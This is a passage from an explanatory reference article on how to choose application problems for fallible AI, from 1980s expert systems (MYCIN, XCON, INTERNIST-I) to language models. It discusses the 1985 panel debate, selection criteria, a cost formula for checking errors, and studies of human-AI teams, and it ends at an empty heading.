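# Choosing Application Problems for Expert Systems and Other Incompletely Understood AI

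## Why choose the problem to suit a system that will sometimes fail?

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge drawn largely from human specialists, often written as if-then rules. Companies and universities built many in the 1980s. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems Wall* (1985), the text of an exhibit for lay visitors, reported several hundred in industrial use, for tasks from canning soup to planning space missions. These programs were useful, but they sometimes gave wrong answers in cases their builders had not foreseen.

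A system is incompletely understood if its builders cannot state in advance all the cases in which it will give a wrong answer. Expert systems and the neural networks behind current AI both fit that description. Builders can try to improve such a system, but they can also choose a problem where somebody will catch a wrong answer, or where a wrong answer does little damage. The reasons for choosing problems this way go back to a 1985 debate about the limits of expert systems, and following that debate requires knowing how an expert system reaches an answer.

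### Rules, knowledge base and inference

*Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, 1982) defines expert systems by their problems, which are hard enough to require a specialist. These systems are also commonly called knowledge-based systems because their performance depends on the facts and rules of thumb that specialists use. A typical system has a knowledge base that holds the rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an inference engine, which is a general procedure that matches rules to facts and draws conclusions. *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog* (Hillyer, 1985) calls the if-part of a rule the antecedent and the then-part the consequent.

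The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to help doctors identify and treat bacterial infections. The University of Calgary's *Advanced Information Systems* reproduces one of its rules. In paraphrase:

- **If** the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood, with no known source elsewhere in the body),
- and the culture came from a site that is normally sterile,
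- and the organism probably entered through the gastro-intestinal tract,
- **then** the evidence suggests, with strength 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a kind of gut bacterium.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify the organism, the inference engine collects every rule that concludes something about identity and turns the conditions of those rules into new goals. It tries any other rules that bear on a condition, and if there are none, the program prompts the clinician for the answer. The engine then combines the strengths using fixed arithmetic. Suppose the clinician is sure of the first two conditions and gives the third a certainty of 0.8. The engine multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's strength, so the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a different rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with strength 0.4, the total becomes 0.56 + 0.4 × (1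 − 0.56), or about 0.74. The rule strengths are specialists' judgments of how strongly one thing suggests another, and were not derived from counts of patients.

An ordinary program contains knowledge too. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe a payroll program, which contains a good deal of accounting and tax law. Its programmers have decided in advance how it will use that knowledge, so it can do little besides compute payslips. A knowledge-based version could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change an employee's taxes. Because of this flexibility, its builders no longer have a short list of the things it will do.

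### Davis's argument

In August 1985 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the field's main conference, held a panel in Los Angeles called "Expert systems: How far can they go?" Terry Winograd of Stanford chaired it, and the other members were Randall Davis of MIT, Stuart Dreyfus of the University of California at Berkeley and Brian Smith of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. The year comes from the bibliographic record of Winograd, Davis and colleagues (1985), in *Expert Systems*. The abstract of the later transcript, Davis (1989), in *Expert Systems*, dates the session to 1989 but also states that three years have passed since it took place.

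In his statement "What to do until the theory arrives", Davis argued that expert systems are a weak technology for incompletely understood ideas. Their rule bases will never hold all the knowledge they need, so they are certain to fail occasionally throughout their working lives, unlike the bugs in an early release, which most people expect to go away.

The argument depends most on its middle step, and the way people build rule bases supports that step. Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes building a knowledge base by hand as an ongoing task that may take several person-years, partly because the specialist who has the knowledge often knows nothing about programming. MYCIN's builders tried the rules on many cases and revised them when the diagnosis was wrong. This procedure finds a gap only after a case has exposed it, so the rule base improves, but no one can ever say that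 the last gap is gone.

Designers deliberately leave some gaps from the start. Stefik lists several difficulties in diagnosing machines or patients: one fault can mask the symptoms of another, faults can come and go, and the measuring equipment can itself be broken. Some diagnostic programs deal with masking by assuming there is only one fault. That is a sensible way to get a program working, but it will cause trouble when there is more than one.

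An expert system also usually gives no warning when a case falls outside its rules. Bobrow and colleagues use MYCIN as an example of a program that represents its knowledge explicitly but contains no statement of where that knowledge ends. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had described such a case in 1984. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the diarrhea long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy added that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea anyway. Whether the same wrong answer is nearly harmless or fatal therefore depends entirely on the setting in which the program is used.

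Davis's claim is too strong as a universal statement, since one can write a complete set of rules for noughts and crosses, and perhaps for a small corner of tax law. But where a complete set of rules is possible, a conventional program will often be enough, so there is less reason to build an expert system. The claim looks right for the fields where people wanted expert systems, such as medicine. However, "occasionally" could mean one case in ten or one in ten thousand, and the sensible uses of a system depend heavily on how often it fails.

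### The panel's other answers

Smith objected that a proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. The specification rests on a model, a simplified description of some part of the world, and one cannot prove in the same way that the model fits the world. Smith developed the argument in *Limits of Correctness in Computers*, a report that the electronic newsletter AIList (1985) announced that autumn. His opening example is the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. Even a perfect proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the designers had not thought of the moon.

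Smith concluded that people should use such systems only where they trust the model. That trust is easier to justify in payroll, where the rules in the model are largely the same rules that determine the right answer, than in medicine. Stefik points out that nobody fully understands the anatomy of a natural system such as the human body, so a diagnostician may have to combine several partial models that do not quite agree. Taken strictly, Smith's advice would keep expert systems out of much of the work for which people wanted them. It is still useful as a rule about where to use a system, which is close to what Davis wanted.

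Dreyfus held that an expert system could become competent but never expert. He and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, had described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent performer, proficient performer and expert. In their account, novices follow rules, while experts mostly see what a situation calls for because they have lived through thousands of similar ones. When an interviewer presses an expert for rules, the expert falls back on the kind taught to beginners, so a program built from those rules has a beginner's limits. In a blinded evaluation of treatment advice for ten meningitis cases, however, outside specialists rated MYCIN's advice about as highly as that of Stanford faculty members. Such a small test in one narrow field does not refute Dreyfus, but it suggests that "never expert" is hard to defend as a claim about all tasks rather than only those that need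 broad experience.

Winograd's answer was that a representation creates blindness. To write rules, the builder has to decide which objects and properties the program will represent. The program cannot take account of anything outside that vocabulary, and adding more rules in the same vocabulary does not change this. The cholera case is an example. MYCIN's builders had represented organisms, cultures and drugs, but not what happens to a patient from one day to the next. Adding a rule about cholera would repair that one case, but the program would still have no representation of those daily changes.

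Dreyfus, Winograd, Smith and Davis all expected failures but disagreed about their causes, which matters in practice because it affects where errors should be expected. If Dreyfus is right, most errors occur in the hard cases, where a real expert would add the most and a merely competent checker may be no help. If Winograd is right, they occur in cases that look ordinary from inside the program, so the program gives no warning. If Smith is right, a builder can avoid many of them by staying in fields with good models. Davis's argument is compatible with all three views, because it assumes only that some errors will remain after everyone has done their best, and none of the others denied this.

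### Four criteria

In his 1985 statement Davis promises "ways of proceeding" without listing them. Four criteria for choosing a problem fit his premise:

1. Build an assistant, which proposes, criticises or prepares, and leave the decision on each case to a person.
2. Prefer problems whose answers are hard to produce but easy to check by independent means, so that the check does not fail in the same cases as the system.
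3. Avoid time-critical uses, in which someone must act before anyone could notice and correct a wrong answer.
4. Prefer loosely coupled problems, in which an error in one part changes little in the others.

Builders at the time also asked whether a task was feasible and worth paying for. A task can meet both conditions and still be a poor choice for a program that sometimes fails.

A formula makes it easier to see what the criteria do. It is this reference's own illustration, and none of the panelists proposed it. Suppose a system handles many similar cases. Let S be the saving per case before anyone checks the answer, and c the cost of the check. Let e be the error rate, d the share of errors that the check catches, r the cost of repairing a caught error and L the loss from an uncaught one, meaning a wrong answer that passes the check and that somebody then acts on. The average value per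 case is

V = S − c − e·d·r − e·(1 − d)·L

The factor 1 − d is the false acceptance rate of the check, the share of wrong answers that it passes as right.

| Criterion | Terms it changes |
|---|---|
| Build an assistant | Raises d if the person catches errors; also raises c, and may lower S, because the person's time costs money |
| Hard to produce, easy to check | Lowers c and raises d, while S stays high |
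| Avoid time-critical uses | Keeps d from collapsing to zero; early correction also lowers r |
| Loose coupling | Lowers L, and usually r |

None of the four changes the error rate, e. They are for a builder who has already done what they can to reduce it, or who does not know what it is.

If S = 40, c = 5, e = 0.05, r = 30 and L = 2,000, with amounts of money in any currency, the system gives fifty wrong answers in a thousand cases. If the check catches 90 percent of them, forty-five repairs cost 1,350 and five uncaught errors cost 10,000. Subtracting these and the 5,000 spent on checking from the saving of 40,000 leaves 23,650, so V is 23.65 per case. If the check catches only half, twenty-five errors get through and cost 50,000, and V drops to −15.75. The same system, with the same accuracy, is therefore worth having only if d is above about 0.66, where V is zero.

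Without a better check, d stays at 0.5, and the builder would have to cut the error rate from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent to get V back to 23.65. For a system whose failures nobody can list in advance, that may take years of work with no promise of success. The builder could instead look for a version of the problem in which an uncaught error costs 400 rather than 2,000, which gives V = 24.25. If the use leaves no time for any check, c and d are both zero and V is 40 − 100 = −60.

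A good check also protects against misjudging the error rate, e. V stays positive until e passes about 15 percent when d is 0.9, but only until about 3.4 percent when d is 0.5. The wider margin is valuable because builders estimate e from past cases, and the next batch may differ.

The formula is crude. It uses an average for L, which obscures rare disasters. It leaves out correct answers that the check wrongly rejects. It also assumes that d is known, when in practice d may be as hard to establish as e.

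Davis was writing about rules, but his argument also applies to learned systems. In a large language model, for example, training on examples sets millions or billions of numerical weights, which serve the same purpose as MYCIN's rule base. Nobody wrote these weights, and nobody can read them as statements about the world. The examples cannot cover every case the system will meet, so its builders still cannot list its failures in advance, and some will still occur in use. Winograd's point applies in a different form. No engineer picked the vocabulary, so the gaps come from the training data and the training method, where they are harder to find. Learned systems cover far more ground than expert systems did, and their error rates on many tasks have fallen quickly, which lowers e and makes weaker checks tolerable. But one of the old remedies has become much harder to apply. When MYCIN got a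 diagnosis wrong, a specialist could trace the conclusion to a particular rule and rewrite it. A language model's wrong answer seldom has a single, readable cause, and retraining to remove it can change the answers to other questions.

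## What did builders in the 1980s look for, and did it predict success?

In the 1980s, a company that wanted an expert system could consult published lists of the features a suitable problem should have. Most items concerned whether a team could build the system and whether it would pay for itself. Only a few concerned wrong answers, and those dealt mostly with the project's progress rather than the harm a wrong answer might do.

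### What the lists asked for

*Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System* (Prerau, 1985) lists about fifty attributes of a suitable domain. Prerau's team at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company, had used and revised the list while choosing among possible projects. *How Can Air Force Civil Engineers Use Expert Systems?* (Hazen, 1988) reprints it. Bobrow and colleagues gave a shorter set of guidelines. Slagle and Wick (1988) extended Prerau's list in *A Method for Evaluating Candidate*, after four years of testing their own expert-system software on real problems at the University of Minnesota.

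The lists overlap a good deal because builders obtained their rules in much the same way. A knowledge engineer, the person who writes the knowledge base, watched a specialist work through real cases and asked about each step. This took months, so every list includes a specialist who can spare the time and explain their reasoning. Bobrow and colleagues wanted a specialist who had solved the problem often, and warned against relying on a bright beginner or someone with a new theory. Slagle and Wick were wary even of specialists who taught, because a teacher tends to tutor the knowledge engineer instead of showing how they solve the problem.

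The same method requires test cases. Bobrow and colleagues advised collecting five to ten at the start, and found that asking for them also exposes unsuitable problems. They once turned down a proposed system for designing device controllers, the circuits that connect a computer to equipment such as disks, because every controller had its own requirements and the knowledge behind one design would have helped little with the next. They thought expert systems suit routine tasks rather than rare and exotic ones.

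They also put limits on difficulty. If a task takes a specialist only a few minutes, a simpler program will probably do, and if it takes more than a few hours, it probably draws on too much knowledge to write down. They called common sense a "tar pit" and advised against problems that depend on understanding English, complicated spatial models or people's intentions. These limits reflected the technology of 1986. Language models have since removed most of the reason to avoid problems involving language, but the consequences of a wrong answer do not depend on how the program works.

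Finally, the problem had to be worth solving, and managers had to be willing to commit people and money to it. Bobrow and colleagues also told builders to look for cheaper solutions. At Xerox, for example, repairs to one type of computer disk took up 30 to 50 percent of a repair group's resources, so a team spent three months on a prototype called DARN to help technicians find the faults. Work then stopped for three months. By the time it resumed, a new disk with a single, easily replaced circuit board had taken the place of the old one, and DARN had lost its value.

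| | Prerau | Bobrow and colleagues | Slagle and Wick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's time on one case | A few minutes to a few hours | An hour or two | 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Management | Strong support, including a senior manager to protect the project | Willing to commit people and money | Committed to the end of the project |
| Wrong answers | Users can tolerate some | No criterion | A reasonable number acceptable |
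| Fast response | Should not take much effort to provide | No criterion | Better if the task does not need it |
| Division into parts | Makes development easier | No criterion | Allows the system to grow in stages |

### How Slagle and Wick scored a candidate

Slagle and Wick divided their forty features into twenty-four essential ones and sixteen desirable ones. The technology of the time could not succeed without the essential features, which include a genuine expert and a task that needs little common sense. A project can succeed without the desirable features, such as a task that people perform in many locations, but it will probably be harder.

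The team first gives each feature a weight from 0 to 10 for its importance and keeps the weights the same for every candidate, so that nobody can adjust them to favor a pet project. It then gives each candidate a value from 0 to 10 on each feature. If an essential feature has a weight above 5 and the candidate's value is 3 or less, the team tries to change the application, and discards it if the value stays low. The remaining candidates receive a weighted average:

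candidate value = (sum of weight × value) ÷ (sum of weights)

Slagle and Wick demonstrated the method on two proposals they had received. A power company wanted a system to help inspectors judge whether a concrete dam might fail. Dividing the total of its weighted scores by the total of the weights gave a candidate value of 2,650 ÷ 285, or 9.30. A dating service wanted a program to match its clients, and its proposal scored 1,994 ÷ 285, or 7.00. The dating service's own staff distrusted the idea and thought their customers would dislike it too. Slagle and Wick called this a fatal flaw, but the discard rule did not apply because no essential value fell below 4, and the average still looked respectable.

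The method also shows which change to the application would help most. Raising one value to 10 adds weight × (10 − value) ÷ 285 to the result. For the dating service, convincing everyone that the system would pay off would have raised a value with weight 10 from 4 to 10, adding about 0.21.

One of the essential features is that the task does not require optimal results. Slagle and Wick gave the dam system the full 10 for this and the dating service only 8. They were probably rating whether a system could be useful without always finding the best answer, as an inspector's assistant can. If they had been rating the harm from an uncaught error, the dating service would surely have scored higher, since a missed crack can kill people and a bad match wastes an evening. The power company also hoped that the work could be done by less experienced inspectors, who would be less likely to notice a mistake.

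The feature also has little effect on the result once a candidate passes the discard rule. If the dam system had scored only 4 on it, its candidate value would have dropped from 9.30 to 9.13, still far above the dating service's.

### The items about wrong answers

Prerau discussed errors more than the other authors did. He wanted the people receiving the system to understand that it would sometimes be wrong, and he preferred tasks where they could tolerate some incorrect results, because the team could then put the system into use sooner and users would accept it more easily. For example, he expected users to be less upset by the program's mistakes in a field where the best experts are often wrong. This is good advice for winning acceptance but doubtful advice for containing errors, because in such a field the person checking the program's answer will often be wrong too.

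Two other items on his list are more relevant to containing errors. One is that people should be able to tell easily whether the system covers a given case. Someone could then set aside a case like MYCIN's cholera patient before the program answered, although Prerau's own reason was again that an incomplete system could go into service early. The other is that the expert should have enough reputation to give the system's answers authority, but Prerau added in parentheses that this might not matter where an accepted test of a good result exists. He had noticed that a test can replace trust in the source of an answer, but he did not make this a criterion for choosing problems.

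Prerau discouraged tasks that need an immediate response, as did Slagle and Wick, but only because building a fast system took effort away from collecting knowledge. That objection no longer applies once computers and software tools are fast enough, but people still have no time to catch a wrong answer. This problem may even get worse, because a faster system can act on its mistakes sooner. All three writers also liked tasks that divide into parts, because a team could build and test the parts one at a time. This is related to loose coupling but differs from it, since an error in one part can ruin another even if the team built them separately.

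Slagle and Wick wanted applications in which a reasonable number of errors would be acceptable. They noted that a system's errors are often hard to estimate, and told builders to consider this before starting. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether the number of errors will be reasonable.

Bobrow and colleagues included no criterion about errors. Their article has a section on the fallibility of expert systems, but it deals mainly with public confusion about AI and popular misreadings of mathematical theorems about what computers cannot do. They also gave knowledge engineers the useful advice to define the conditions under which a system's knowledge stops applying, but this advice applies after a problem has been chosen.

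Shortened lists of criteria could also omit the items about errors. Hazen, an Air Force captain, drew mostly on a book by Donald Waterman to write twenty-three questions for senior managers to use in a first screening. None of them covers what happens when the system is wrong, although Hazen recommended Prerau's full list for the final choice. The questions don't cover time either, although one of the fifteen proposals from his interviews was for an urgent task, selecting the stretch of a damaged runway that engineers clear first so that aircraft can fly again (the minimum operating strip). *Choosing a Domain*, a teaching version of the criteria from the University of Texas at Austin, covers the expert, the task and the payoff but not errors.

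### R1 and the Dipmeter Advisor

In 1978 Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and a group led by John McDermott at Carnegie-Mellon University began work on R1. The program took a customer's order for one of DEC's VAX computers, worked out which parts to add or replace, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC had already failed three times to automate this job, at least partly because its conventional programs were hard to understand and change.

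Bobrow and colleagues report that the prototype DEC tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of further work, the product, XCON, had about 3,500. Somewhat less than 40 percent of the added rules made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10 percent made minor ones. About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and the remaining 15 percent extended the task, for example to the layout of cables. So roughly half of the new rules improved work that the prototype was already supposed to do, which fits Davis's claim that such a rule base is never finished.

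DEC almost canceled the XCON project three times. The name "expert system" had led people to expect an expert, and the prototype kept making mistakes. DEC set up a group to sort the reported problems into wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input and misunderstandings, with a specific person responsible for correcting each kind of real fault. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 computers. That figure includes orders it configured incorrectly, but Bobrow and colleagues also report that its configurations were more accurate than before. They were told that XCON was repaying its development cost every few months.

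R1's mistakes were also fairly easy to recover from. If an order left out a part, the customer had to wait for it, and DEC had to wait for its money, because customers paid once the machine was working. These delays were expensive, but DEC could correct the order, and assembling the machine would presumably reveal many of the mistakes. This ease of recovery, which the lists barely mentioned, may help to explain how the project lasted through years of errors.

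Schlumberger, which provides instruments and data analysis to the oil industry, built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret readings from the dipmeter, a tool that measures the tilt of the rock layers around a borehole. The first version, ready in 1980, was so slow that the experts had to wait for it. By 1983, Schlumberger had rebuilt it on a personal computer with a fast display, where analysts could scroll through the readings much as they had on long rolls of paper.

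In the finished system, the user interface took 42 percent of the memory. The knowledge base took 22 percent, or about 30 percent with the inference engine included. Bobrow and colleagues say this was not unusual, since the interface made up a third to a half of the code in systems they knew. A builder who plans only for writing rules will badly underestimate the work. The interface can also help catch errors, because an analyst who sees the original readings beside the program's interpretation may notice that the two do not fit.

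Bobrow and colleagues derived their guidelines partly from these cases, so the cases cannot confirm them. They regarded all three of their main examples, including a Xerox design assistant called Pride, as successes. A feature that successful projects share may be just as common among failures.

### Did the lists predict success?

*Advice for Building Expert Systems*, a 1994 article in the journal *Interfaces*, found that such advice was often contradictory and resembled proverbs, with little evidence behind it and little explanation of when it applied. The three lists contain examples. Prerau recommended taking the knowledge for any one part of a field mainly from a single expert, to avoid disputes. Bobrow and colleagues warned that relying on one expert can leave blind spots, and reported that the Dipmeter team learned late in the project that its first expert worked very differently from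 several others. Each recommendation makes sense in some projects, but neither list includes a way to tell which projects those are. Slagle and Wick required that experts agree on what a good solution is, but also favored tasks that involved subjective judgment. A task can have both features, but a team that already wants a project can easily find an item to support it.

The best-known evidence on what became of the systems is Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial expert systems in a catalog compiled in 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Many systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, the company could not keep its developers or manage the change from development to maintenance, or its priorities had shifted. Failure to meet technical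 or economic goals did not seem to be the cause.

Most items on the lists concerned whether a team could build a system that worked and was worth the money, and many of the abandoned systems apparently met both conditions. Gill's results therefore show that meeting them was not enough to keep a system in use, but not that the lists were useless. The results make some items look better, such as Prerau's attributes about users who welcome the system and Slagle and Wick's desirable feature of managers who will pay for follow-on work. The survey is also less clear about errors than it first appears, because "users did not accept it" could describe people who feared for their jobs or people who had seen too many wrong answers from a system that met its official targets.

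Other studies disagree about individual criteria. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarizes a test of nine possible causes of success on 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont. The problem's importance and the developers' characteristics mattered. The test found no evidence that the problem's difficulty or management support mattered, though both were prominent on the lists. However, most of the DuPont systems were very small and were each built by one person, who may not have needed much from management. A study of six systems in three other companies, half of them failures, did find that management support mattered.

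Nurminen and colleagues compared twenty hypotheses with eight systems that they had helped to build at Nokia between 1986 and 1990. Only two of the eight had a narrow scope, and the evidence on whether it helped was mixed. They explained that a small change in the field, such as a new technology, can make a narrow system useless, while a broader, rougher one may still cover part of the work. None of the eight had the stable environment recommended by Prerau and by Slagle and Wick. One configured telephone exchanges, a job much like R1's, and handled several hundred deliveries before the company stopped using it because that business had declined. Nobody could have predicted this from criteria about the task's difficulty or its experts.

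It is hard to judge the criteria from these studies because they all cover systems that somebody decided to build, and usually ones that somebody considered worth reporting. If nearly every system in a catalog had a cooperative expert, readers cannot tell from the survey how much a cooperative expert matters, because there are almost no systems without one to compare. The proposals that builders rejected, like the device controllers, do not appear at all. Counts based on publications have a similar problem. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature and found few reports of expert systems actually in use, whereas *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440. The later figure gives some idea of how widely companies used the technology, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

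The surveys also lacked the data needed to test the four criteria about containing errors. They recorded whether a system stayed in use or satisfied its users, but not how many wrong answers got past a check or what losses those answers caused. A system could stay in use for years while causing losses that nobody traced back to it. The closest thing to evidence is an occasional account of why one system failed. One such account concerns CabCon, a program that Nurminen and colleagues built to design cables. Its rules could not produce enough of the different structures that customers needed, and it had no graphical interface in which an engineer could easily correct its proposals. Each weakness made the other worse, and CabCon never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use.

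## Should the system assist a person or decide by itself?

Bobrow and colleagues called Xerox's Pride program a designer's assistant because it would lack some design knowledge at every stage of its development. Engineers using Pride could supply that knowledge as they worked, whereas CabCon's users had no easy way to correct its proposals.

Pride assisted an engineer, who made the decisions. When a system decides by itself, its output takes effect without a person deciding the case. An assistant costs more to run because someone has to spend time on the cases, and the expense is justified only if that person improves the result. Experiments and clinical trials show that people often do, but that in some tasks they make the system's answers worse.

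### What the person contributes

Pride helped engineers design paper transports, the rollers and belts that move sheets through a copier. Its knowledge base included constraints on the parts. For example, an idler, a roller with no drive of its own, had to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller driving the paper. If a design broke this constraint, the program tried the remedies stored with it, widening the idler or narrowing the driver. Sometimes neither worked, because rollers of that size were unavailable or a wider one would rub against another part. The program then prompted the engineer for guidance.

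In return, Pride kept track of details that would overwhelm an engineer, such as which parts of a design depended on which others. It could also check designs that engineers had made without it. In one test it found flaws in a design, helped locate their source and proposed a new design without them. This was useful because some engineers at Xerox could produce a plausible design but could not analyze it. However, when Bobrow and colleagues wrote, Pride had not yet entered regular use, and its success so far was on test problems.

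The engineer can also catch a wrong answer before it does harm. If the system designs a roller that would rub against its neighbor, the engineer can reject the design before anyone builds it.

A third argument for assistants is that a named person remains responsible. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' diagnoses, contrasts the licensed clinician, whom a patient can identify, with an AI system, for which developers, hospitals and users share responsibility. When a clinician is responsible, the patient has someone to question and the clinician has a reason to be careful. But responsibility does not help the clinician notice errors. If clinicians must sign off on hundreds of outputs without time to examine them, their responsibility mostly determines who is blamed when an output is wrong.

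### From oracle to toolkit

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh learned what doctors could contribute by first building a program that made little use of their help. The program, INTERNIST-I, which they developed in the 1970s, covered all of internal medicine. Its profile of each disease listed an average of 85 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Each finding had two numbers, one for how strongly it suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had it.

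Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, recalls that a doctor typically needed 60 to 90 minutes to run a single case through INTERNIST-I. The doctor had to translate the patient's record into terms from the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, enter them, and watch the program slowly work towards a diagnosis. Its builders had always intended it to aid physicians, but in practice the doctor supplied facts and waited for an answer.

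Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, and his colleague Fred Masarie later called this the "Greek Oracle" model. Their paper *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) argued that the model's ambition had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic expert systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an assessment in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had reported that few programs, if any, had active roles as consultants to physicians.

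Few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, as Miller points out, and they often know exactly what the program lacks. When the team evaluated INTERNIST-I on difficult published cases in 1982, they found that it could not fully represent the course of an illness. In acute appendicitis, for example, pain may start around the navel and move to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, with fever following. A patient with Crohn's disease, a long-lasting inflammation of the gut, may have had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time before any pain around the navel. A doctor who had heard both histories would be unlikely to confuse them, but the program represented them as the same findings, except that one patient's pain was "acute" and the other's "chronic".

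The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), used the same knowledge base on a desktop computer but answered smaller questions, in seconds or a few minutes. A doctor could look up the usual findings of a disease, or enter a few puzzling findings and get a ranked list of possible diseases. For example, entering fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count produced a list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. The doctor could also enter a suspected diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and other findings worth checking next.

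In his lecture slides *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller (2002) describes the doctor as the system's "pilot". He concludes that evaluators should test the doctor and the program together, because a program's score on its own is a poor guide to what a doctor will achieve with it.

Doctors also had to learn how to use the toolkit. The team gave sessions at meetings of the American College of Physicians and found that a one-hour lecture was not enough even for highly capable doctors, who needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that QMR's commercial sales eventually faltered because buyers received too little training, though he has no data to prove it. Anyone budgeting for an assistant should still include the cost of training users.

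### Four ways to divide the work

QMR and INTERNIST-I both assisted doctors but required different work from them. Assistant designs differ mainly in what the person does before seeing the system's answer, and this affects which errors go uncaught.

| Design | What the person does first | How an error can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: the system proposes and the person approves | Reads the system's answer | The person accepts it without working through the case |
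| Criticism: the person proposes and the system criticizes | Reaches an answer | The system misses the error, or the person ignores a correct warning |
| Comparison: both judge separately | Reaches an answer without seeing the system's | Both make the same mistake |
| Sorting: the system sorts the cases and the person takes the hard ones | Works on the cases the system has selected | The system puts a hard case among the easy ones |

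Having a person approve the system's answers saves a lot of work, since reading an answer is usually quicker than producing one. But the answer may influence how that person sees the case. Sánchez suggests that clinicians who form their own hypotheses first are more likely to treat the system's output as one piece of evidence, while others anchor on it and defer to it when they disagree. He presents this as a framework for thinking about reliance and has not tested it.

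A system that criticizes a person's answer avoids this problem because the person has already reached one. Miller's slides describe an experiment, published by Clement McDonald in 1976, in which nine physicians received computer suggestions based on 390 protocols, for example about the side effects of drugs. The suggestions more than doubled the physicians' response rate, from 22 percent of 385 events without a suggestion to 51 percent of 327 events with one, but the physicians still did nothing about nearly half of the events with a suggestion.

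Doctors can be right to ignore a computer's warning. In a later trial, also in Miller's slides, a hospital's computer warned doctors when a laboratory test they were ordering appeared redundant. They canceled 300 of 437 such tests and overrode the other 137 warnings. A review of the patients' charts found that 41 percent of the overrides appeared justified.

If a critic misses an error, the person is usually no worse off than without the critic, unless they have come to rely on it. But the person still does the whole job, so the saving S has to come from better answers rather than less work.

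Comparison takes the most work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an example, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the image went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected it. The researchers found that two radiologists and the AI did better than conventional reading. The AI could not influence the radiologists' first judgments, but the program still had to pay both radiologists.

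Sorting cases can save the most labor, and it suits people who dislike routine work. Bobrow and colleagues reported that DEC's technical editors were more satisfied after XCON arrived, because they could concentrate on the interesting orders. But classifying a case as easy is itself a decision, and if nobody reviews the easy cases, the system decides all of them by itself.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian breast screening data to evaluate software that scores each examination from 1 to 10. An older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one to 93.5 percent. If radiologists had looked only at the examinations given the top score by the older version, they would have missed about one in eight of the cancers that screening found.

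### Do people catch the errors?

The most useful general evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

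The losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but these supplied only about a tenth of the data. The combination of person and AI tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing which of the system's answers to reject.

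Nearly all these experiments used systems older than today's language models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, the pattern suggests that adding a person will lower average accuracy in more of them. But a person can lower average accuracy and still make the system more valuable. A doctor might overrule several correct answers with little harm, then catch the one error that would have killed a patient. An experiment that counts right answers would record this as a loss, even though the formula gives a gain when L is large.

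A more recent trial, which Sánchez reviews, found a similar gap with a language model. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial may overstate how well the model would do in practice, though, because someone had already written up the cases. With a real patient, a doctor first has to find out which facts matter.

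Assistance has worked better in detection. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, software can mark possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 685 patients in which such software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In another, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. The gains in the first trial were mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimeters. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

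The difference between these tasks probably has something to do with how quickly a person can check the system's output. An endoscopist can look directly at the spot the software has marked, and a false mark takes only a moment's attention. A physician who disagrees with GPT-4 about a diagnosis has no equally quick way to find out which diagnosis is right.

### The MASAI trial

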